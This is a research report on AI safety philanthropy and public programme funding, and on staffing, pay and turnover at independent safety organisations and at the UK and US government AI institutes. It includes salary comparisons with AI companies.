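Coefficient requires employees to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't decline, and to get approval before accepting payment from anyone else. Rules about friendships, shared offices and marriages are much harder to write.

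### Company contributions to public programmes

The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for alignment research. Its funders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The institute also tests models developed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Manifund found no published breakdown of the contributions, so it is hard to say how much the project would lose if a company withdrew after a critical report.

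The pool supports research projects, while taxes pay for the institute's own testing staff. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, more than four times the whole pool. A company that withdrew its contribution could therefore reduce funding for some researchers but could not close the institute. The institute depends on the companies far more for early access to their models than for money, and public funding does not guarantee that access.

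Company support makes up a much larger part of Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £100 million of public money for the lab and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which let the lab use the companies' AI systems for free. Providing the credits probably costs the companies less than they charge customers for the same use.

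The lab can't spend credits on salaries or on another company's models. Its scientists may build their methods around the two suppliers' systems, and switching would then take time and money. In the same announcement the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain should not rely entirely on technology built overseas. The lab's work could also give the government a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models another part of government examines.

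NVIDIA has pledged computing power worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on AI agents. Most will go to the wider research community, and some to Imperial College London and to laboratories led by the University of Oxford and University College London. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* links the pledge to Britain's ambition to become a global centre for AI governance and security.

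Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it stands to lose from any rule that slows data centre construction. Its gift will help researchers who lack computing power, but will also familiarise them with Nvidia's hardware. Some of the work will use Nvidia's security software. The company and its partners have yet to agree on the technical design, the providers and the commercial terms. Those details will show how much say Nvidia has over which projects receive the computing power.

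Officials in all three programmes may avoid annoying a contributor. A government could reduce this risk by publishing what each company gives, not letting contributors help choose projects, and setting aside enough money to continue if one of them leaves. The last safeguard would be expensive for the Biosecurity Lab, since replacing all the credits at face value would cost twice its public budget.

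### The charge that donors steer AI policy

Some critics think a small group of donors has gained influence over AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, says organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

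The Stanford Review makes the case in more detail, arguing that a network of donors and nonprofits planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and used the Hugging Face break-in to promote it. A week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, provided organisational support. One of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview, and Encode has received money from SFF. METR and Redwood then published their 91-page investigation in late August.

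These connections are weaker evidence than they look. When one couple supplies about half of a field's money, many of its organisations will share a funder whether or not they work together. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in themselves, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. The people who signed the letter worked for AI companies, so their salaries did not come from these donors.

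Coefficient does claim some influence. Berger wrote in 2024 that policymakers would have responded more slowly to chatbots such as ChatGPT without the work of Coefficient's grantees. He told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people involved. He considers this a public service. A critic could reply that one donor's grantees would then become the government's experts, which is a fair concern if the government has few other places to recruit.

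Defenders also question the critics' motives. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. It cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That is far more people than belong to any philanthropic movement. However, the poll does not show how they formed this view, and donors such as Coefficient also fund journalism about AI.

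Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the opposite accusation, that Coefficient won't fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. If Coefficient wanted the slowdown that the Stanford Review describes, a group campaigning for a pause would be an obvious one to fund. Coefficient might still prefer less confrontational allies, so Elmore's complaint weakens the Stanford Review's account without disproving it.

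## Recruiting and keeping staff in independent research organisations

According to Manifund's figures, philanthropic giving to AI safety will more than triple between 2025 and 2026. The number of people doing technical safety research has been growing by perhaps a fifth or a quarter a year. An organisation that wins a large grant therefore still has to compete with AI companies and other grantees for staff.

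### Absorptive capacity

An organisation's absorptive capacity is how quickly it can turn extra money into good research. It depends on how long the organisation takes to find and train suitable people, and on how many new people its experienced staff can supervise.

A hypothetical laboratory has 15 researchers, five of them senior, and each senior can supervise two juniors. If two juniors become senior within a year, the laboratory has seven seniors, who can supervise 14 juniors, so it can grow to 21 people. If one senior also leaves that year, it can grow only to 18, adding three people instead of six. To reach 30 people, it would need ten seniors, so even if nobody left, it would have to recruit three from elsewhere or accept worse supervision.

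MATS, which runs fellowships that pair new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others limits technical organisations even when they have money. These organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision, and they trust a recommendation from a researcher they know more than credentials or publications. A few larger organisations could have taken on more staff but had internal limits on headcount. MATS chose whom to interview and reported impressions rather than measurements, so its findings don't show how many organisations are short of supervisors.

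AI may make senior people even more valuable. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A laboratory might then expand its research by buying computing power instead of hiring, but would still need someone who can judge the results.

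Growth also creates work that researchers may not be good at. MATS's 2024 study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, found that organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted people who could run experiments. Those with 10 to 30 staff also prioritised managers and good communicators.

Some of the delay comes from how organisations hire. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. At that pace, a third of a two-year grant would pass before the new hire started.

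Applicants said that some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Yet one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who immediately looked qualified. Many of the applicants volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating searches may be overrepresented. Employers' complaints included CVs that AI had tailored so closely to the job that applicants couldn't discuss the experience they claimed.

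### Headcounts and growth plans

METR had a team of about 20 in late 2024, according to its job advertisement *Technical Recruiter*. In November 2026 it listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff, so it had grown by at least 60 per cent in about two years. FAR.AI planned to grow faster, at least doubling its 15 researchers during 2026. BlueDot plans to go from 20 staff to about 50 over the next year.

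*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best recent estimate for the whole field, with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. The technical figure covers 67 active organisations, including AI companies. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 300.

The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers thought the result was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the data. Another noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years and suggested that the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200.

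The growth rate is also uncertain. The analysis gives 21 per cent a year, but it assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, which overstates the field's size in earlier years and so understates growth. Growing from 300 to 600 people in three years implies 26 per cent a year, though part of that rise comes from counting more organisations. At these rates, 600 people in September 2025 would have become roughly 760 to 800 by December 2026.

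Company safety teams are small too. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated from company staffing that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### What Coefficient is paying for

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI are meant to make both organisations much larger. Redwood's grant is more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year. If half of that went on computing power and each researcher cost $600,000 a year including overheads, the rest would pay for about 29 researchers.

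Coefficient Giving has made a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. It says the grant is more than double its support over the previous four years combined, so its average annual support is now at least about 2.7 times its previous level. This is consistent with Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. Epoch is expanding its work on data and benchmarks and starting programmes on the economics of AI.

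Coefficient encourages grantees to budget for extra computing power, which they can absorb more easily than new staff, who need training. Higher salaries help an organisation recruit a particular researcher, but the independent sector gains only if that person would otherwise have worked outside it. If two grantees use Coefficient's money to bid for the same researcher, the main effect is to raise that researcher's salary.

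Coefficient Giving is also trying to bring in new founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025), it complained that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, adds talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out what founders can get:

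- **To develop an idea:** $200,000 to $2 million, usually over 9 to 18 months.
- **To launch and grow an organisation:** $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months.
- **To work on a larger scale:** $20 million to more than $200 million, for exceptional founding teams or organisations with a strong record.

Founders may pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. They can apply for more money whenever the work is going well, perhaps after only three months.

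New organisations can also weaken existing ones. If a senior researcher leaves the 15-person laboratory to start another, the old laboratory grows half as fast and the new one begins with a single supervisor. Coefficient advises prospective founders to talk to people already working on the problem, and it will consider funding a new team inside an existing organisation instead. It particularly wants founders from AI companies, because they would add to the independent workforce rather than move from one part of it to another. Its support for Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, shows how much it will commit to a founder it trusts.

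### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, argued that the field had too few grantmakers. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers could assess proposals or find founders. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient often filled fewer posts than it had planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

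A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was unconvinced and quickly named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work, often without long experience in AI safety. The commenter argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that SFF may be doing harm if the work takes rare expertise.

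Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient admires might still be short of money for several reasons. It may want to rely less on Coefficient, but money from other donors is scarcer. The extra work it would do with more money may be useful but not cost-effective enough for Coefficient to fund. It may have found a use for more money only after its last grant, or it may be waiting because no grantmaker has time to investigate.

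More grantmakers would shorten the queue and let Coefficient review its grantees more often. They might also help other donors give, since Coefficient advises dozens of them. But they would not make a project below the threshold worth funding. Muehlhauser's reply therefore supports a narrower claim than the original appeal, because some of the funding gap exists for lack of projects good enough to fund.

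The commenter's $10 million may also be harder to spend than it sounds. At the salaries METR advertised in 2026, that sum would pay 20 to 35 researchers for a year, and METR now lists only 25 technical staff. METR could spread the money over several years or buy computing power, but it could not easily hire that many good people at once.

The two sides were partly discussing different jobs. Muehlhauser said the new grantmakers would spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and finding people to create it, which takes far longer than judging applications. SFF mostly judges applications, so its speed doesn't show that Coefficient could find founders just as quickly.

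Coefficient also has a supervision problem, because it can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers. The commenter who had evaluated grants for SFF had been told that Coefficient wanted people with about six years' experience. Muehlhauser answered that generalist posts often suit new graduates, and named four colleagues who had joined early in their careers and directed large sums within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, so their success is weak evidence of other graduates' chances.

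In September, Coefficient still said staff time was its main limit. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams, or about $23 million per person if they give away $1 billion this year. Other funders are also short of staff. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Schmidt's website still listed no successor by November.

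### Pay and moves between employers

METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertised a research post in Berkeley at $285,548 to $503,116 a year. METR (2026) offered up to $428,581 for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience. Other nonprofit employers pay less. Survival and Flourishing Corp, for instance, offered software engineers $250,000 to $350,000, and a 2027 fellowship at Schmidt Sciences pays $160,000.

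METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. But as a nonprofit, METR can't offer shares, which can be worth much more than salary at those companies. Anthropic's staff have pledged an estimated $23 billion of stock to charity. METR can't receive any of that wealth because it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's head, Beth Barnes, writes that the central constraint on METR's work is hiring excellent researchers and engineers. METR has to assess increasingly complicated arguments about the safety of companies' models, so it needs people those companies would also like to hire. Barnes adds that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, because pay at the companies is rising so fast.

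People move both into and out of independent research organisations. Barnes did alignment research at OpenAI before leading METR. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at Coefficient for years, is now on METR's technical staff. METR also lists Ryan Greenblatt, whom Coefficient described in September as Redwood's chief scientist. Such moves strengthen one independent organisation, but another may lose a senior person, and Cotra's move took an experienced person out of grantmaking.

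One researcher left METR for OpenAI after about 1.7 years. The researcher said they wanted to study whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and expected to do this better inside OpenAI. But they thought the average research engineer who wanted to do good should choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Another researcher moved from Redwood to Anthropic and wrote a year later that their output had been relatively low, largely because they had not found projects with good enough core ideas. They still planned to stay for the time being because their current projects would be hard to do elsewhere. Neither account mentions pay, though people may be reluctant to name money as a motive. Access to a company's models and colleagues is clearly among the things independent organisations compete against.

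### Training programmes

Fellowships are the usual way into technical safety research. MATS plans to run at least three cohorts a year, each with more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors, according to its recruitment notice *Program Talent Manager*. Across all programmes, organisers expect 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. That is three or four times the estimated technical workforce of 2025, although many places are short or part-time and some people take more than one.

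Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so there are many more beginners than people who can supervise them.

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded an organisation. Apollo Research came out of the programme. But working in AI safety can mean relying on another short grant. MATS checked on 18 fellows from one cohort five months after their extended fellowships ended. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. The group is tiny, but it shows that a high placement rate can include few permanent jobs. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 72 did another fellowship afterwards.

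AI companies also use fellowships to recruit. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* describes a four-month programme that pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing power. More than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. Independent organisations would struggle to match this, since few can offer both training and a company job at the end.

Experienced people need a different kind of help, because a long unpaid search is harder for someone with a family and a good salary. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career-transition funding programme to BlueDot. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers people changing careers up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 such moves. BlueDot also runs a five-day course for founders. The course's 50 participants so far have raised more than $10 million from outside funders.

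Employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. Some wanted longer assessments, while others suggested four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people but produce less research. MATS recommends that mentors rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as judgement and independence, so that employers who don't know the mentor can compare candidates.

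### Burnout and turnover

The main figures on burnout come from a survey of 80 people that Spencer Greenberg discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Fifty-nine per cent reported burnout and 68 per cent had trouble switching off from work. About half said psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

These figures are weak evidence about independent research organisations. The respondents included people working on animal welfare and other causes, and people with problems may have been more willing to answer. The survey did not follow anyone over time, so we can't tell from it how many of the 45 per cent left. Such figures are also not unusual for research careers. In a much larger survey by the journal *Nature*, 51 per cent of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental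 health concerns.

The strain could come from ordinary causes such as repeated applications for short-term funding, long hours and a shortage of managers. Fear of what AI might do may add to it, but nobody can say how much without a comparison between people in secure and insecure jobs. The distinction matters to funders because longer grants would reduce job insecurity but do little to ease fear of AI.

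Evidence on turnover is even weaker. It consists largely of personal accounts, and people who write about a move may differ from those who leave quietly. Staff lists include only current staff, so they don't show how many people left METR as it grew from about 20 people to more than 32.

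## Pay in government institutes and how much turnover it explains

Suppose an institute hires 100 specialists in the same month, and a quarter of those who remain leave each year. After one year 75 are left, after two years 56, and after four years 32. For a turnover rate t and a period of n years, the rule is:

remaining staff = starting staff × (1 − t)ⁿ

If a fraction t of the remaining staff leaves each year, half the original group will have left after ln 0.5 / ln (1 − t) years. That is about 2.4 years at 25 per cent turnover and about 4.3 years at 15 per cent. The average stay at 25 per cent turnover is longer, at four years, because a minority stay for a very long time.

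The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave in any year. But organisations often lose recent recruits faster than longer-serving staff, and people hired together on fixed-term contracts can all leave at once.

The turnover rate also counts every departure equally, whatever the person's role. Suppose an institute has ten teams of ten, each including a leader. If one junior leaves each team, turnover is 10 per cent, but every team still has its leader. If two leaders leave and nobody else does, turnover is only 2 per cent, but 18 people lose the person who directs their work.

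Leaders can also be slow to replace because some posts at the UK institute (AISI) need security vetting. The highest level usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in Britain, according to AISI's careers page. Offering a higher salary doesn't help an expert who has just moved from abroad meet that requirement.

### How the UK institute pays its specialists

Most technical offers at AISI fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for people who could develop controls for future AI agents. The salary combines a base that follows civil service pay levels with a technical allowance that brings the total closer to what specialists could earn elsewhere. Staff receive both in their monthly pay and can spend the allowance as they like.

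The institute also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, excluding the allowance, to a pension. The table adds this contribution to the advertised scale.

| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
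| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

A level 5 researcher on £110,000 gets £61,620 in base salary and £48,380 in allowance. With the pension contribution of £17,851, the package costs the institute £127,851, before payroll taxes and other benefits. If the contribution were calculated on the full £110,000, it would be £31,867, or about £14,000 more. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 raises only the allowance, so it adds nothing to the pension.

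The post sits outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists, which 36 public organisations had adopted by May 2026. The institute justifies the exception by saying the work requires deep expertise. Emran Mian, the top official in the institute's parent department, explained in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) that departments set their own digital pay but remain subject to central controls on headcount, pay and spending.

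The institute has paid large allowances from the start. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported that the institute's first adverts, in 2023, offered salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. One of those posts, leading the analysis of AI safeguards, combined a base salary of £54,710 with an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. The top of the range has risen by £10,000, or about 7 per cent, in the three years since.

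### American and European pay rules

The US centre is part of NIST, which uses broad pay bands instead of the 15 grades that cover most federal office staff. In NIST's pay tables (2026), non-supervisory scientists in Washington earn $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), an advert for people to test advanced AI models, covers both bands and so offers $121,785 to $197,200.

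The upper figure is a federal ceiling. Washington staff receive a 33.94 per cent supplement for the local cost of labour, but a law cited in the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) caps pay, including the supplement, at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. Someone who starts at the bottom of band V can therefore earn at most about 16 per cent more than their starting salary unless the ceiling rises, as it did by 1 per cent in 2026.

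A few senior scientific posts have a higher limit. The Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) allows basic pay of up to $228,000 for them if the agency has a certified system for judging performance. Including bonuses, total pay in such an agency can reach $292,300, the Vice President's official salary.

NIST can fill the testing posts under direct-hire authority, which is meant for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. NIST can then skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. This saves time but does not raise the pay ceiling. NIST can extend an appointment for up to four years without another competition. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest.

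Other conditions limit who can take the job. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 advert for an AI research scientist at the centre, requires US citizenship, whereas the UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. The post also requires a drug test and annual financial disclosure. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars staff from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a recruit from an AI company may have to sell their shares in it.

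The EU's AI Office hires specialists mainly as contract agents or temporary agents. Contract agents doing graduate-level work belong to function group IV and can usually stay at the Commission for no more than six years. Temporary agents doing similar work have administrator grades, which start at AD5. An AD5 recruit earns a basic salary of roughly €6,000 a month, and contract agents start on lower pay.

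Those amounts are hard to compare with British or American salaries because EU staff pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and those who move from another country usually get an expatriation allowance of about 16 per cent. Even so, the grades depend on qualifications and years of experience, which does little to raise the pay of a 27-year-old whom several AI companies want to hire.

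### What the companies offer

London allows the fairest comparison because Anthropic advertises a role there, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, that covers AI control and stress-testing alignment methods, which the UK institute also studies. By mid-2026 the advertised salary was £260,000 to £370,000. The minimum is 1.8 times the top of the institute's pay scale, or about 1.6 times counting the institute's pension contribution but not Anthropic's benefits.

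| Employer and work | Location | Advertised salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, technical staff | London and other British cities | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| Anthropic, alignment research | London | £260,000–£370,000 | Yes |
| US centre, model testing | Washington rates | $121,785–$197,200 | No |
| METR, technical research | Berkeley | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| OpenAI, safety of self-improving AI | San Francisco and London | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes |

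A specialist could leave the US centre for METR and earn at least 45 per cent more than the federal pay ceiling. Government institutes therefore have to compete on pay with independent organisations as well as companies.

The gap has also grown quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised the same London job at £250,000 to £270,000, so the maximum rose by £100,000 in about half a year. In May, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher to prepare for AI systems that improve themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. By October, the range in OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* was $380,000 to $500,000. Some of these increases may have come from seeking more senior people rather than paying more for the same experience.

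Leaders can earn still more. OpenAI offered $555,000 and shares for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on severe risks (Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity*). On the UK institute's published scale, the most senior specialists earn only £10,000 more than those one level below, although losing them would do the most damage.

### Shares

Salaries understate the difference in pay because companies also pay staff in shares. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 at $1.5 million per employee, across roughly 4,000 staff. A few very large awards can raise such an average well above what most employees get.

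Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its roughly 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, including about $1.1 billion in stock-based pay, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The stock-based pay averaged about $208,000 per employee for the quarter, or $830,000 a year, which is more than four times the top salary at the US centre.

Even this accounting figure leaves out much of what Anthropic had promised its staff. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that the company could not count the cost of its restricted stock units, a common kind of share award, until it listed its shares. Most of these awards pay out in full only after four years of service. Someone who leaves early usually gives up a large part of the award, so shares help a company keep staff as well as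 attract them, and make it expensive for an experienced company researcher to move into government.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* valued all outstanding options and share awards at $83 a share and divided the total by the number of employees, getting nearly $44 million each. This average does not show what a government specialist would gain by moving to Anthropic. Holdings vary enormously, and the calculation does not subtract the average of $2.91 a share that holders must pay to exercise their options. Most of the gain from such cheap options belongs to people who received them when Anthropic was worth far less, whereas a specialist who joined today would get shares priced near the current market value.

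### Does low pay make people leave?

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it was hard to recruit model testers who could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). His remark concerned recruitment, and turnover rates don't count people who turn down a job.

There is more direct evidence from Britain. In a 2026 advert for a pay and reward lead, AISI calls pay, reward and retention top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The postholder will work on the technical allowance, prepare proposals for individual senior staff and develop "non-standard reward approaches". The creation of this post strongly suggests that AISI's leaders think pay affects whether people stay.

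However, the advert doesn't give the number of staff who have left, and it combines retention with recruitment. The institute's leaders may also focus on pay because they can change it more easily than they can reduce the pressure of testing a model before its release. The advertised post is an ordinary civil service job. It pays £44,620, about £20,000 less than the lowest technical salary, with a pension contribution of £12,926 and no mention of an allowance.

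Higher pay can make other public employees less likely to quit. Falch (2011), in *Teacher Mobility Responses to Wage Changes*, studied Norwegian schools that paid teachers about 10 per cent extra because they had trouble filling posts. Several schools gained or lost the premium, so Falch could compare the same school with and without it. The premium cut the probability that a teacher would quit voluntarily by about six percentage points.

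From 2001 North Carolina tried a smaller payment, an annual bonus of $1,800 for certain maths, science and special education teachers in secondary schools with high poverty or low test scores. *Would higher salaries keep teachers in high-poverty schools?* (Clotfelter and colleagues, 2008) compared them with teachers who narrowly missed out and found that the bonus reduced turnover by about 17 per cent. The same reduction at an institute with 25 per cent turnover would lower its rate to about 21 per cent, and it would take 3.0 years instead of 2.4 for half of a cohort to leave.

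An AI institute might not get that result. A teacher who leaves one school can often expect similar pay at the next, so a modest bonus may decide whether they stay. For the level 5 researcher on £110,000, a 10 per cent rise would add £11,000, which is only 7 per cent of the gap to the bottom of Anthropic's London range. The rise could still help to keep someone who likes the work but finds London expensive, though probably not someone who has already decided to maximise their income.

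In *The Wage Structure and the Sorting of Workers into the Public Sector*, Borjas (2002) studied the gap across the whole American workforce. As private employers increasingly paid their most skilled staff much more than others, government pay remained more equal, and the government found it harder to attract and keep highly skilled people. The US centre's narrow top band fits this pattern. But the finding concerns broad groups of workers over decades, so it is not a basis for predicting how many of a few dozen AI specialists will leave next year.

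Everyone who joins an institute accepts lower pay from the start. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard (The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). People like Davies presumably knew roughly what companies paid, so the initial gap alone can't explain why they would leave two years later. Pay could still explain it if the gap widened or if they came to need more money, for example after having children or buying a home.

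Some departures had causes other than pay. The White House forced out Collin Burns as director of the US centre within days of his appointment because he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Geoffrey Irving left the UK institute to lead his own organisation, Resolution.

Stress is another cause of turnover. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarising a September 2026 report in the Financial Times, wrote that several employees of the UK institute had taken sick leave because of stress. The Financial Times linked burnout and low morale there to the pace of testing unreleased models and to fear of what the technology might do. A former employee said believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Higher pay might persuade some people to tolerate the stress for longer,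 but it would not reduce it.

Some researchers take jobs that pay less. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in 2026 and turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the risks of superintelligent AI. METR's salaries are high enough that he may have given up little besides shares, so his choice doesn't show that he would have worked for a government for half the pay.

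Pay therefore probably contributes to turnover, and may do even more to discourage people from applying. Nobody outside the institutes can calculate how much turnover it explains, because the UK and US institutes publish salary ranges but not annual departures by seniority, length of service, leavers' next employers or the results of exit interviews. They also do not publish how many candidates reject offers because of pay. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) mentions departures from the US centre but does not give a total.

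Job adverts can't show how many staff have left. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* had eight entries, four of which only invited people to register interest. A short list could mean that few people had left, that the institute had quickly replaced those who did, or that it lacked permission to hire.

If pay is a major cause of departures, they should rise after companies improve their offers and fall after the institute increases the technical allowance. The institute could test this by comparing staff who received an increase with similar colleagues who did not. It may already be collecting the data, because the new pay and reward lead will maintain its evidence on salaries and the labour market. Publishing the number of departures by broad level and year would let outsiders check the results, though in a small team these totals could identify individuals.

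## Political instability and staff losses at the US centre

If a change of president or a dispute with an AI company can close a government institute, change its duties or remove its director, some specialists will leave early and others will never apply. The US centre is a good place to look for this effect because it has had three names in the three years since it was founded, and two of its directors have left within months of each other.

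Suppose NIST offers a researcher a four-year appointment, with a one-in-four chance at the end of each year that a political decision ends the job. The researcher would serve about 2.7 years on average (1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42). A recruit from an AI company may also have given up shares to join, and will not get them back if the job ends after a year.

Losing applicants can matter as much as losing staff. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress he wanted the centre to recruit people for "tours of duty". If tours last two years on average, a centre with 30 specialists must replace 15 a year. Six months without recruits would leave it seven or eight people short, a quarter of its staff, even if nobody left early.

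### The dismissals of 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director under President Biden, announced her departure in early February 2025, soon after President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Heads of government bodies often leave when the president changes, so her departure alone is weak evidence of instability.

Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, described press reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15 per cent. The reported cuts targeted people still on probation, the trial period for new federal staff. The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, could have lost over half its staff because it was little more than a year old and most of its people were on probation.

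NIST seems to have dismissed far fewer people than that. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* gives a total of 73 for the whole agency, but the figure comes from a summary written by a language model and has no breakdown for the institute. This evidence is too weak to establish how many AI specialists lost their jobs.

Many more people left NIST without being dismissed. By early 2026 the agency had lost more than 700 positions, about a fifth of its earlier workforce, through resignations and other voluntary schemes, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, leaving 289. That is almost a quarter of its staff if it hired nobody in that time.

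The laboratory is separate from the AI centre, so its losses are only a rough guide to what happened there, but they show how losing staff can slow a technical testing team. The laboratory checks encryption products before federal agencies buy them, and a recent sample of 30 checks averaged 348 days each. The programme's manager said the queue would be much shorter if the team had kept its staff.

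The people most willing to resign under voluntary schemes are also often those who can most easily find other work, a group that in 2025 included anyone who knew how to test an advanced AI model. Selective dismissals might avoid this problem.

### New names and a changing mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first name change in June 2025, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed inside NIST, and Burkhardt noted that it would keep working with the agency's other AI programmes. Its new mandate gave more weight to national security and to foreign AI models.

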